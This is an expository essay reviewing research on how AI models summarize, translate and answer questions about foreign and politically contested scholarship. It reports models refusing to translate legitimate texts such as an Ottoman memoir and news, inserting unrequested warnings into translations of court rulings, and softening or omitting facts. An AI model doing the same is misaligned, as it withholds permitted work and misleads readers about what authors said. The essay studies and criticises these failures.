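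The team blames Gemini's mistake on safety training, which it thinks led the model to rewrite violent history in milder language. This would make the mistake similar to soft censorship, in which a model answers but slants or omits notable facts. A simpler explanation is that Gemini confused 寇 ("bandit") with 常, which looks a little like it and appears in the very common word 日常 ("everyday"). One phrase isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would use many violent phrases, some with harmless lookalikes and some without, and check whether the model softened both kinds.

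Whatever the cause, a summary makes such errors harder to notice. Someone who reads a transcription with reversed columns or a nonsensical phrase will suspect an error. A model that summarizes the transcription will probably turn it into smooth English, and the reader will have no reason to doubt that the prisoners' re-education included everyday drama.

### Findings that grow broader

Summaries can also broaden an author's claim, even when the source text is clean and in English. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

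Researchers checked whether models dropped the limits on who or what a finding covered, turned a past-tense result into a present-tense truth, or turned a result into a recommendation. In one case, the original paper reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary left out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a general claim that the drug is safe.

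Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one of these broad claims. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did. The second column gives the results when Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
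| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The study's best-known result, that the first three models overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases, is the difference between those models' rates and the original 20%. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in every model that received both requests, except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

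Claude 3.7 Sonnet made broad claims in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate in the originals. The difference was not statistically significant, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold and might well have met it with more abstracts. The result is therefore weak evidence that Claude's summaries matched the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for a journal's digest for doctors. The specialists made broad claims less often, and the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. The difference in how many summaries contained a broad claim is smaller than 4.85 times. If half of the human summaries had contained one, for example, this odds ratio would mean that 83% of the AI summaries did.

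Some of the changes are slight. DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated", and many doctors would not have objected. The models also date from early 2025 or before, but the tendency may persist. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models rated broad scientific claims more highly than either scientists or the public did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred such claims for reporting research while people clearly disliked them.

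Every text in the Peters and Chin-Yee study was in English, so foreign languages can't explain the overgeneralization it found. A model summarizing a Portuguese article in English could overgeneralize in the same way and also mistranslate. If the Braga historian wrote that families left four parishes after the foresters came, a summary might say that state forestry drives people off the land. This would turn her finding about four places into a contribution to an international theory she may not hold.

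A method that treats present-tense verbs as a sign of general claims would need changing for Portuguese history. Scholars in that field often narrate past events in the present tense, so a model that translates the verbs literally could turn an account of particular events into a general claim in English.

### Whether to translate or summarize first

An AI model can translate an article and summarize the translation, summarize the article in its original language and translate the summary, or produce an English summary in one step. Ryu and colleagues compared the three methods by summarizing English news articles in 24 other languages. A separate AI model scored how well each summary matched the facts in its source, from 1 to 5.

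For widely used languages, translating first did clearly worse with one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. That method scored 3.89, compared with 4.32 for summarizing first and 4.33 for the one-step method. With Qwen3.5-9B, the three scores were almost identical, at 4.51, 4.50 and 4.57.

Summaries with similar scores can contain different errors. In the Wikipedia case mentioned earlier, translating first turned an accusation into the reason for sanctions. Summarizing first also made the charge more serious, by saying that someone had "officially accused" the man. The output language affected accuracy too. A model summarizing one article about Scottish football correctly reported a Scottish Cup semifinal in German, but called it the final in Hungarian and a Champions Cup semifinal in Turkish.

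In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) had models translate news articles from languages such as Armenian, Georgian and Somali into English, summarize them, and translate the summaries back. These summaries scored worse than the best summaries that models wrote directly in the original language.

That comparison sets the longer route against the best of several models, but it is fairer to compare a model with itself. Google's Gemma 3 scored lower by the longer route in 12 of 13 languages, by about 3 points on average, on a measure of how many words appear in the same order as in a human summary. On a second measure, which compares meanings instead of exact words, the average gap was only 0.2 points. Both scales run to 100, although scores on the second vary little in any case. Translating twice may therefore have changed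 the wording more than the content, but confirming this would have required human readers, whom Palen-Michel and Lignos couldn't afford to hire.

Neither study scored English summaries of foreign texts, so neither shows whether it is better to translate or summarize the baldio article first. There is still reason to expect the order to matter, because a translation system might use "villager" for both *vizinho* and *morador*. Translating first would then remove the distinction before the summary is written.

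If the model summarizes before translating, it may write in Portuguese that only the *vizinhos*, and not the *moradores*, had rights to the common. The system then has to translate both words in one short sentence. Translating both as "villagers" would create an obvious contradiction, so the system would probably find two different terms. But this works only if the summary keeps the distinction.

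### Nearly equal scores in ten languages

There is also evidence that models summarize other languages about as faithfully as English. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on summarizing texts in English and nine other language varieties, including European and Brazilian Portuguese. An AI judge scored each summary for faithfulness from 1 to 10.

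| Model | English | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.67 | 9.63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 9.57 | 9.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.73 | 9.66 |

These results are evidence against the idea that models simply become unreliable outside English. But all nine varieties have plenty of training text, so the results might not hold for a language with less, such as Urdu.

The test texts were also unlikely to expose reframing. They came from software screenshots, such as error messages and settings pages. Professional translators had translated the text from English, and people had reviewed the translations. The Portuguese texts therefore contained English categories from the start. They had no equivalent of *vizinho* and *morador*, no reply to a Portuguese scholar and no scanning errors. The models also summarized each text in its own language, so they didn't have to translate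 anything into English.

Fahimi and colleagues think the high scores no longer distinguish good summaries from mediocre ones. A summary can be faithful to its source and still leave out most of what a lawyer needs. When eight models summarized contracts, their faithfulness scores fell between 0.92 and 0.98 out of 1, but their summaries kept between 14% and 46% of the important details about people, products and legal terms.

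As an alternative, GPT-4.1 listed the facts in each text and labeled each one as a main point or a supporting detail. One of the new scores multiplies the share of main points that a summary keeps by the share of supporting details that it drops. GPT-4o's summary of a page of camera settings kept three of the four main points and two of the three details, so it scored 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25. A smaller model's summary kept two main points and one detail, and scored higher, at 2/4 × 2/3 = 0.33.

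Fahimi and colleagues intend this score for short digests and advise against relying on it alone where details matter. For foreign scholarship, the score would also depend on what a model classifies as essential. If GPT-4.1 labeled the difference between *vizinho* and *morador* a supporting detail, a summary of the baldio article would score higher if it omitted that difference.

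## Translating politically contested texts

An English reader who distrusts summaries can paste a whole article into a chatbot and ask only for a translation, and may expect the translation to preserve the author's political views.

Suppose a Ukrainian historian writes in Ukrainian: "In 2016 the occupiers banned the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars." A model might refuse to translate this, or add a warning that the subject is disputed. It might soften "banned" to "restricted", or replace "the occupiers" with "the Crimean authorities", a name that Russia would accept. It might write "The Mejlis was banned", which hides who banned it. It might also translate her less accurately than it would translate a historian with more conventional views. Researchers have looked for changes like these, though seldom in scholarly writing. Some of their evidence comes from recipes, but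 most comes from speeches, news and court rulings.

### Refusals and added warnings

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that language models often refuse to translate unsafe text, so its researchers used Google's conventional translation service for all such text. Conventional translation systems attempt nearly any text.

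Early refusals also affected ordinary news. The GDELT Project, which monitors the world's media, reported in a blog post during Joe Biden's presidency, *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, that language models routinely refused to translate mainstream articles. Some models changed the tone, for example by turning "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies". Others inserted comments, which could make a Russian government statement about Ukraine seem to admit that it was false. A second post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, added that models refused to translate news about Islam, indigenous peoples and discrimination far more often than other news. The posts gave no counts and didn't name the models, so they are evidence that the problem existed but not of how common it was.

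In *LLMs for Translation* (2025), the historian Merve Tekgürler measured how often Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to translate a text much closer to scholarship, the memoir of Osman Agha. He was an Ottoman subject who spent eleven years as a prisoner of war in Austria and finished his account in 1724. Tekgürler sent 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences one at a time and got no translation for 208. A second attempt produced translations for 34 of those, leaving 174 sentences (23%) untranslated.

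Ottoman Turkish is hard for a model, so Tekgürler repeated the test with a published German translation of the memoir. About 19% of the German sentences also remained untranslated, which suggests that the content was the main cause. Google's safety filter rated sentences for hate speech, harassment, danger and sexual content. It blocked sentences as sexually explicit mainly where Osman Agha describes his relationship with an Austrian noblewoman. It blocked sentences for harassment, alone or together with hate speech, throughout the memoir. Blocked sentences rated as hateful, harassing and dangerous were more common near the beginning and end, around his capture and escape. A historian would have lost some of the most important parts of the story. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5, and a filter might rate a whole chapter differently from isolated sentences.

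Among newer models, warnings may be a bigger problem than refusals. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, in French, German, Italian and English versions. The table shows how often each model refused to translate or added a warning.

| Model | Refused, all directions | Added a warning, all directions | Added a warning, into English |
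|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% | 41.2% |

Gemma 4 almost never refused to translate, but it added warnings to two in five of its translations into English, which a count of refusals would miss. Such warnings can include phrases like "a horrific act of sexual abuse". Readers can ignore a warning set apart from the translation, but if the model works it into the text, they may mistake it for a court's judgment or for the opinion of a historian who deliberately described an atrocity without comment.

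The researchers chose the 100 most disturbing passages they could find in more than 15,000 rulings, and 89 of them involved sexual content or minors. The results are therefore more relevant to histories of wartime atrocities than to an article about borders or land reform. The two models that refused most did so more often when the instruction was in the language of the source text, so it is better for English readers to ask in English. Refusals also varied when the researchers repeated a request, so a second attempt may work.

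Telling a model to translate faithfully can make it refuse more often. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a small Llama model refused to translate up to 8% of the posts in some sets of social media posts when its instructions included preserving profanity, a higher rate than without those instructions. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that further training on translation reduced the same model's refusals in every language tested.

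Current chatbots seem fairly willing to translate harmful material. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine ordinary tasks involving harmful texts. On average, the models carried out translation more often than any other task. Developers may intend this. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models let them transform some restricted material if the user supplies it, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Refusal is now probably a minor problem for most political history, so changes within complete translations deserve more attention.

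### Agency and emphasis in UN speeches

Gao and Wang (2026), in *A tale of two 'contexts'*, compared English versions of 16 Chinese speeches to the United Nations General Assembly from 2008 to 2023 by the UN's professional interpreters and by GPT-4o. Their prompts gave GPT-4o roughly the information an interpreter would have: the speaker's position and political stance, the audience and the year. They concluded that the interpreters amplified the speakers' stances, while GPT-4o stayed literal and diluted important ideological markers.

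Lingnan University's account of the study, published by Asia Research News, gives some examples. An interpreter said, "Vaccination is our powerful weapon against COVID-19", where GPT-4o wrote, "Vaccines are a powerful weapon against the pandemic." Another interpreter began a sentence with "We need to enhance coordinated global COVID-19 response", while GPT-4o began, "International joint prevention and control must be strengthened". In the second example, only the interpreter's version makes clear who has to act.

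For a scholarly reader, GPT-4o's versions may be better. Chinese often omits the subject, and if the speaker didn't specify whose weapon the vaccines were, the interpreter added "our." GPT-4o's "must be strengthened" is clumsy, but it leaves open who should act, just as *fechou-se o baldio* leaves open who closed the common. A historian studying how China assigned responsibility during the pandemic would want to know that the speaker had left it vague.

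The loss is clearer with metaphors. When one speaker compared the world's peoples to passengers in the same boat, the interpreter kept the image, while GPT-4o wrote only of working together for mutual benefit. GPT-4o reduced 52.63% of the culturally specific metaphors to their plain meaning, while interpreters kept the metaphor and also conveyed its meaning in 31.6% of cases. Those percentages would fit a sample of only 19 metaphors (10 of 19 and 6 of 19), so they are rough estimates at best.

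Human interpreters are not a neutral standard. *Reconstructing solidarity discourse through conference interpreting* (2024) found that UN interpreters strengthened the language of solidarity so much that their editing amounted to ideological intervention. *Negotiating intersubjectivity by interpersonal and appraisal shifts* examined Chinese government press conferences, where the interpreter, who worked for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, tended to strengthen the praise and soften the criticism in journalists' questions.

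A diplomat's speech is meant to persuade, and an interpreter may reasonably help it do so. Readers of a journal article need to know what the author claimed, so a literal translation is usually safer. But a historian who builds a polemical essay around a metaphor could lose as much from a literal translation as the UN speaker did.

### Translation quality across political groups

A model could also put some politicians at a disadvantage by translating them badly. Lerner and Yvon (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, using speeches from the European Parliament. Five models, from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 between 21 languages, in 420 combinations of source and target language.

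Lerner and Yvon scored the translations with BLEU, an overlap measure they applied sentence by sentence, and COMET, a program trained to estimate how people would rate a translation. Neither score is fully comparable across language pairs, so they ranked the Parliament's eight political groups separately for each pair, from 0 points for the group with the worst translations to 7 for the group with the best. If a model translated all the groups equally well, each would average 3.5 points.

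The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Its last column gives the actual overlap scores for translations into English.

| Political group | Average points, overlap | Average points, COMET | Overlap score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left (NGL) | 1.06 | 0.34 | 39.76 |
| Center left (S&D) | 5.08 | 5.47 | 41.59 |
| Greens and regionalists (EFA) | 3.81 | 1.06 | 39.90 |
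| Liberals (ALDE) | 4.73 | 5.16 | 41.12 |
| Center right (EPP) | 4.65 | 5.81 | 41.31 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 3.33 | 4.32 | 40.07 |
| Eurosceptic right (EFD) | 3.33 | 3.44 | 41.54 |
| Members of no group, many from the far right | 2.00 | 2.40 | 39.78 |

All five models did best with the three large mainstream groups and worst with the far left and the members of no group. Performance therefore differed between insiders and outsiders rather than between left and right. The Greens scored slightly above average on overlap but near the bottom on COMET.

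Scoring the political groups by rank hides how small the differences between them are. The best- and worst-translated groups are less than 2 points apart on a 100-point scale when the target language is English, and the Eurosceptic right is a close second. The source language matters far more. The same model scored 46.8 when translating the Parliament's sentences into English from Portuguese and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

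The groups also talk about different subjects, some of which may be harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon found that topic and party each had an independent effect, so topic doesn't seem to explain everything. Outsiders may also use more sarcasm and insults. Human translators handle these in many ways, so a good machine translation would match the official one less often.

Neither score measures whether a speech became milder or harsher in translation. If the pattern extends to scholarship, historians who reject their field's accepted terms might get slightly worse translations than those who use them. Parliamentary speeches are only weak evidence for this, and Lerner and Yvon recommend checking their results with human judges.

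### A loaded word in a recipe request

Models can also make political guesses when a text is ambiguous. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, tested this by asking eight models to translate an English recipe without naming the target language. Each request indicated the target only by the word "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or the more neutral "neighbour". They wrote the requests in 17 languages and used recipes for both national dishes and ordinary pancakes. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large and four from China.

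All eight models translated recipes into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani. Requests in Hebrew produced Arabic translations, and requests in Thai produced Lao ones. Changing the framing word could change the target language. With "aggressor", Mistral Large translated some recipes into Russian for requests in Spanish and Portuguese, but with "coloniser" it almost stopped translating. The models rarely refused, and GPT-5 and Claude were more likely than the others to ask which language the user meant.

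Gorovaia and colleagues collected 15,680 responses from 1,568 different combinations of model and request. They repeated each request ten times at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical, so the repeats add little information. Russian was the most common foreign language for almost every pairing of model and framing word, and its share was higher for pancakes than for national dishes. Some of the results may therefore reflect a general tendency to choose Russian, whatever the framing word. The paper's abstract describes the Chinese models as resolving the conflicts silently, but in the results three of the four Chinese models are among those that explained their choices most often.

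This exact problem won't arise when someone asks for an article in English, but a model could make a similar guess within the text. A historian of Lviv who writes "the occupiers" may mean the Soviets, who took the city in 1939 and again in 1944, the Germans, who held it in between, or both. If a model writes "the Germans" for clarity, it narrows her accusation, and a reader of the English can't tell. The recipe experiment makes such guesses plausible but doesn't show how often they happen in longer texts, where context usually helps.

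Gorovaia and colleagues also cite Smirnov's *The Language You Ask In* (2026) as evidence that translations of a Ukrainian document change with the language. But Smirnov asked a model to analyze the document, and what models write in their own analyses is a separate question from how they translate.

### Names that take a side

The names of places and people cause the most persistent trouble, because a translator cannot leave them out. In *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation*, Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky (2026) had ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translate controversial texts between Hebrew and English. They examined how the models translated terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria". ChatGPT-4 leaned left when translating into English and right when translating into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini kept closer to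 the source texts. Newer models have replaced all three.

A model with a fixed political bias should favor the same side in both directions of translation, so linguistic habit may be a better explanation. "Judea and Samaria" is the Israeli government's name for the West Bank and is common in Hebrew, but in English it usually signals support for Israel's claim to the territory. A model that followed Toury's law of standardization by always choosing the most common name in the target language would write "West Bank" in English and "Judea and Samaria" in Hebrew, so its political slant would appear to change with the language.

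Suppose one Israeli historian writes *Yehuda ve-Shomron* (Judea and Samaria) and another deliberately writes *ha-Gada ha-Ma'aravit* (the West Bank). If the English version uses "West Bank" for both, the two historians will seem to share a position even though they disagree. As with *vizinho* and *morador*, the translation merges two terms, but here it hides a difference in political views.

Human translators have long faced the same choice. *Contested naming practices in the Palestinian–Israeli conflict* compares how governments, other institutions and news outlets handled contested names when translating two political plans.

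Sometimes a contested event has no neutral name. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, includes an AI analysis of how Russian and Ukrainian state media cover Crimea. The Russian articles cite the official 96.77% support in the 2014 referendum and refer to historical ties, while the Ukrainian articles call the same event an "illegitimate annexation". The Russian articles also link Mejlis leaders to extremism, and the Ukrainian articles describe Russian persecution of the Crimean Tatars.

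One way to be neutral is to use words that neither side would reject. For places, a name from outside the dispute can help. English writers often use "Liancourt Rocks", after a French whaling ship, for the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. For events, neutral wording is usually vague. "The change of control in Crimea" offends few people because it leaves out who did what. If a historian had accused Russia of an invasion, this translation would remove the accusation.

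A translator can instead be neutral towards the author, adding nothing to her position and removing nothing from it. The translator then doesn't need to find an impartial name, and a bilingual reader can check the translation against the source text. The table compares three policies for translating a Russian historian who writes of Crimea's *vossoedinenie* ("reunification") with Russia.

| Policy | English wording | Advantage | Risk |
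|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the author's term | "The reunification of Crimea with Russia" | Her position is visible | Readers may think the translator shares it, or miss which event she means |
| Use the English convention | "Russia's annexation of Crimea" | Readers recognize the event at once | She appears to condemn what she approves of |
| Give both | "The reunification [usually called annexation in English] of Crimea with Russia" | Readers learn both her position and the event | Repeated notes clutter the text and may suggest that she raised the dispute herself |

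Translators of scholarship should probably default to giving both names once, in a note clearly marked as the translator's, and keeping the author's term after that. Quotations should always keep the original speaker's term. The conventional English name is suitable when the choice of name implies no political position, as with "Florence" for *Firenze*.

The default of translating names literally works badly when a name is ordinary in one language and partisan in the other. An Israeli geologist may write *Yehuda ve-Shomron* out of habit, but "Judea and Samaria" would make her sound like a campaigner in English. "West Bank", with a note giving the Hebrew, would be closer to her intention. A translator therefore has to know which other names the author could have used and what choosing them would have meant. A user can ask a chatbot to list the contested names in a text before translating it,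 but the list may miss some, so someone who knows the language should check it.

Authors sometimes can't choose freely what to call an event. Since March 2022, Russian courts have punished people for calling the invasion of Ukraine a war. If a historian in Moscow writes "special military operation", she may be stating her opinion or only being cautious, and a translator usually can't tell which. Changing the phrase to "war" would describe the event more accurately for English readers, but it would also attribute to her a word she may have avoided for her own safety. The translator can keep her phrase and explain the law in a note.

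## Asking a model about contested history

A bilingual reader can check a translation against its source text, but a model's answer to a question such as "Who owned the baldios?" may have no single source. Unless the model searches the web, it composes the answer from what it learned in training, and the wording and language of the question affect which accounts it draws on. Similarly, when a reader supplies a document and asks what it means, the model makes the judgment, even if it takes the facts from the document.

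Researchers usually ask a model the same question in several languages and compare the answers. Most of their questions concern inventions, politicians and current policy, and few involve disputes among historians.

### Who invented the radio?

Italians usually credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov, whom they honor every year on Radio Day. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. The models came from American, Chinese and French developers and included GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which were all recent when the study ran in June 2026. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?"), while others offered two names ("Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?"). Each model received every question five times.

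Two of the 11 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then recorded which claimants each answer named and whether it acknowledged a dispute, though neither coded its own answers. Of the 75,896 answers they coded, 60.5% presented the credit as contested, and 34.9% favored one claimant but mentioned a rival or some doubt. The other 4.6% presented one claimant as settled fact and left out all rivals, which Guey and colleagues call *erasure*.

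Models named different people depending on the language of the question. The table compares how often they named a claimant when asked in the language of the country that claims him and when asked in the other eleven languages combined.

| Claimant | Claimant's language | Answers in that language that named him | Answers in other languages that named him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
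| Bi Sheng (movable type) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Mendeleev (periodic table) | Russian | 100% | 100% |
| Edison (light bulb) | English | 84% | 84% |
| Wright brothers (airplane) | English | 99% | 98% |
| Bell (telephone) | English | 100% | 100% |

Guey and colleagues found that the odds of a model naming a claimant were 1.80 times as high in the claimant's own language, after adjusting for answer length, the claimant's prominence and other factors. A claimant who would otherwise appear in half of the answers would therefore appear in about 64% of them. The average gain was smaller, at 6.3 percentage points, partly because models already named many of the claimants almost every time.

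Leading Anglophone figures such as the Wright brothers, Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton appeared in 98–100% of answers, whatever the language. So did Marconi, Dmitri Mendeleev and the German car maker Karl Benz, but Thomas Edison did not. Worldwide fame seems to explain these results better than being Anglophone does, although English-language books and films have strongly influenced who becomes famous worldwide.

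National commemoration may account for part of the language effect. The researchers counted eight kinds of official honor, such as holidays, stamps and statues, and found a larger effect for claimants who had more of them. Yet Choe Yun-ui, a Korean printer with none, gained 11 points in Korean. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained very little of the effect. Guey and colleagues suspect that the wider body of writing in each language matters more, but they had no access to the models' training text.

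As a control, the study included magnetic resonance imaging, whose rival claimants all belong to English-speaking countries. It reports little or no language effect there, but models named two of the three claimants about 4 points more often in English. Popov's gain of 37 points is far too large to dismiss because of this difference, but Meucci's gain of 6 points is less certain.

The study counted how often a name appeared, whether or not the answer supported the claim. More mentions of Popov also don't necessarily make an answer more accurate, since Guey and colleagues describe his reputation as the inventor of radio as the product of a Soviet campaign.

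### What someone who asks only in English may miss

An English speaker who asks who invented the radio will probably learn that the credit is disputed, since models omitted all rival claimants in only 0.8% of their answers about radio. But in languages other than Russian, about half of those answers did not mention Popov. An answer can describe a dispute between Marconi and Nikola Tesla and seem balanced to anyone who has never heard of Popov. Mentioning a dispute may even make the omission harder to notice, because readers assume the answer covers the main positions.

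Models left out every rival claimant in 11.2% of answers to open questions, which name no claimant, but in 3.1% of answers to questions that named two. The study's overall figures mostly reflect questions with names in them. Judging by the number of answers, models received 15 questions about radio in each language, only one of which was open. For open questions alone, asking in the claimant's language multiplied the odds of naming him by 3.01. People who ask open questions in English, as most people presumably do, may therefore miss more than the overall figures suggest.

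Naming a rival claimant in the question is an effective remedy, since answers then included him 84–91% of the time. But the person asking has to know the name already. Someone who asks "Why did Salazar plant forests?" without having read the baldio article has no reason to ask about its claim that the land belonged to the villagers.

Guey and colleagues conclude that people who speak only English will tend to get the most Anglocentric account available. That is plausible, but their main comparison combines eleven languages, so the 48% for Popov covers answers in Danish and Hindi as well as English. His absence is a disadvantage for nearly everyone who doesn't ask in Russian, not only for English speakers.

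It is also unclear whether an English speaker could avoid the problem by asking in Russian and requesting an answer in English. The models answered in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking in Russian from the effect of answering in Russian.

### Romanian history in four languages

In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) put 14 statements that bear on national identity to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, then write a short essay.

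Answers in the four languages agreed almost completely that the Romanian lands had been part of the Ottoman Empire to varying degrees, and that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. They differed where national traditions disagree, such as on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918, two years before a treaty confirmed that Hungary had lost it to Romania. The Hungarian answers on Transylvania scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the most common answer across all models and languages.

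Russian answers scored 0.31 on whether population, language and culture continued in Dacia after the Romans withdrew, a question Romanians and Hungarians have long used to argue about who was in Transylvania first. Russian answers scored only 0.15 on whether Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to public welfare were "irrefutable".

Cocu and colleagues single out Russian and Hungarian as outliers, but their method can't establish that English gives the neutral account. It compares each language with what models usually answer, not with what historians have concluded. If the models relied on English-language histories when answering in several languages, the English answers would match the usual answer even where those histories were wrong.

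Chance also affects the answers. When Cocu and colleagues asked the same yes-or-no questions four times, between 19% and 25% of model-statement pairs, depending on the language, produced at least one different answer. English was no more stable than Hungarian. A strong word such as "irrefutable" may also be easier to accept in one language than in another. The study is reasonable evidence that national disputes affect the answers, but its exact scores are probably unreliable.

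### One document, two interpretations

Supplying a document doesn't remove the effect of the language in which questions are asked. Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 a statement from May 2019 in which Ukrainian civic groups listed "red lines" for Volodymyr Zelensky, who had just become president. He used the same English text in two conversations but asked his questions in Russian in one and in Ukrainian in the other.

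The two analyses largely agreed on the facts, including who had signed the statement and that Zelensky had won 73% of the vote, but their judgments were very different. In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", and described the statement as a manifesto that limited an elected government's sovereignty. In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" restraining the authorities from below. Smirnov traces the first interpretation to Russian state rhetoric and the second to Western liberal political science.

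Both analyses might pass a fact-check, but two historians who each relied on a different one would write different accounts of Ukrainian politics. This is reframing, and in the Russian case it moves the document away from the usual English categories.

Smirnov ran only one conversation in each language, so some of the contrast may be chance. Each conversation began with a request to translate the statement, presumably into the language of the conversation, and any slant in that translation could have influenced the later analysis. He didn't ask in English. An English answer might well resemble the Ukrainian one, since both would draw on Western political vocabulary, and English readers could mistake it for neutral analysis because they share its assumptions.

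A much larger study, *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), did include English. It had four models write letters, reports, story outlines and other texts about 60 current issues, using 36,000 requests per model in English and Chinese. Another AI model judged how favorable each text was. The table shows the share of texts on China-related issues that were entirely favorable, and the share of texts on US-related issues that were mostly or entirely critical.

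| Model (developer's country) | Favorable on China issues, English | Favorable on China issues, Chinese | Critical on US issues, English | Critical on US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

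All four models wrote more favorably about China-related issues in Chinese than in English. On US-related issues, the two Chinese models were clearly more critical in Chinese, while the two American models were slightly less so. Lim and Röttger summarize that models favor the US when asked in English and China when asked in Chinese, but the American models' totals fit only the part about China. The US-related issues, which came from Chinese news, also include China's cooperation with Russia and its panda diplomacy, so a critical text isn't always critical of the US.

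Even so, the results make it hard to treat English as a neutral baseline. An English speaker who asks about Chinese policy also gets an answer with a political leaning. The English answer may be more accurate on some subjects, such as censorship, but a reader can't infer that just from its being in English.

### Soft censorship

A model can also protect a government or a reputation by leaving things out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *hard censorship*, in which a model refuses to answer, from *soft censorship*, in which it answers but omits or plays down important facts. A description of Salazar that covered his balanced budgets and wartime neutrality but not his political police would be soft censorship. The paper uses "censorship" whether or not anyone intended the omission.

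Researchers analyzed how 14 models from 2024 responded to "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. An AI model checked whether each description connected the person with particular crimes, human rights or development goals. If at least 80% of the models mentioned such a connection and one did not, the researchers counted the omission as soft censorship.

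Refusals made up 3.3% of all answers, and their pattern suggests that Russian, Chinese and American companies are most cautious about politics at home or among their country's allies. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures, and DeepSeek wouldn't discuss Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often about people from the US and other developed countries. A few refusals, however, came from models that didn't recognize the name.

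The results on omissions are much less clear, as Noels and colleagues acknowledge. Baidu's chatbot rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out. But this result depends on a few people, because enough models agreed on a crime, or on a person's efforts against one, for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. Anthropic's Claude also had a high rate of omission. The models that omitted most tended to write the shortest answers, which suggests some of the apparent censorship was only brevity.

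A more serious weakness of the 80% rule for anyone interested in Anglophone framing is that it can detect a fact that one model leaves out, but not one that nearly all of them leave out. If every model ignored Salazar's political police, the test would find nothing wrong. Most of the models came from Western companies, so the test would probably miss omissions they had all learned from English-language writing.

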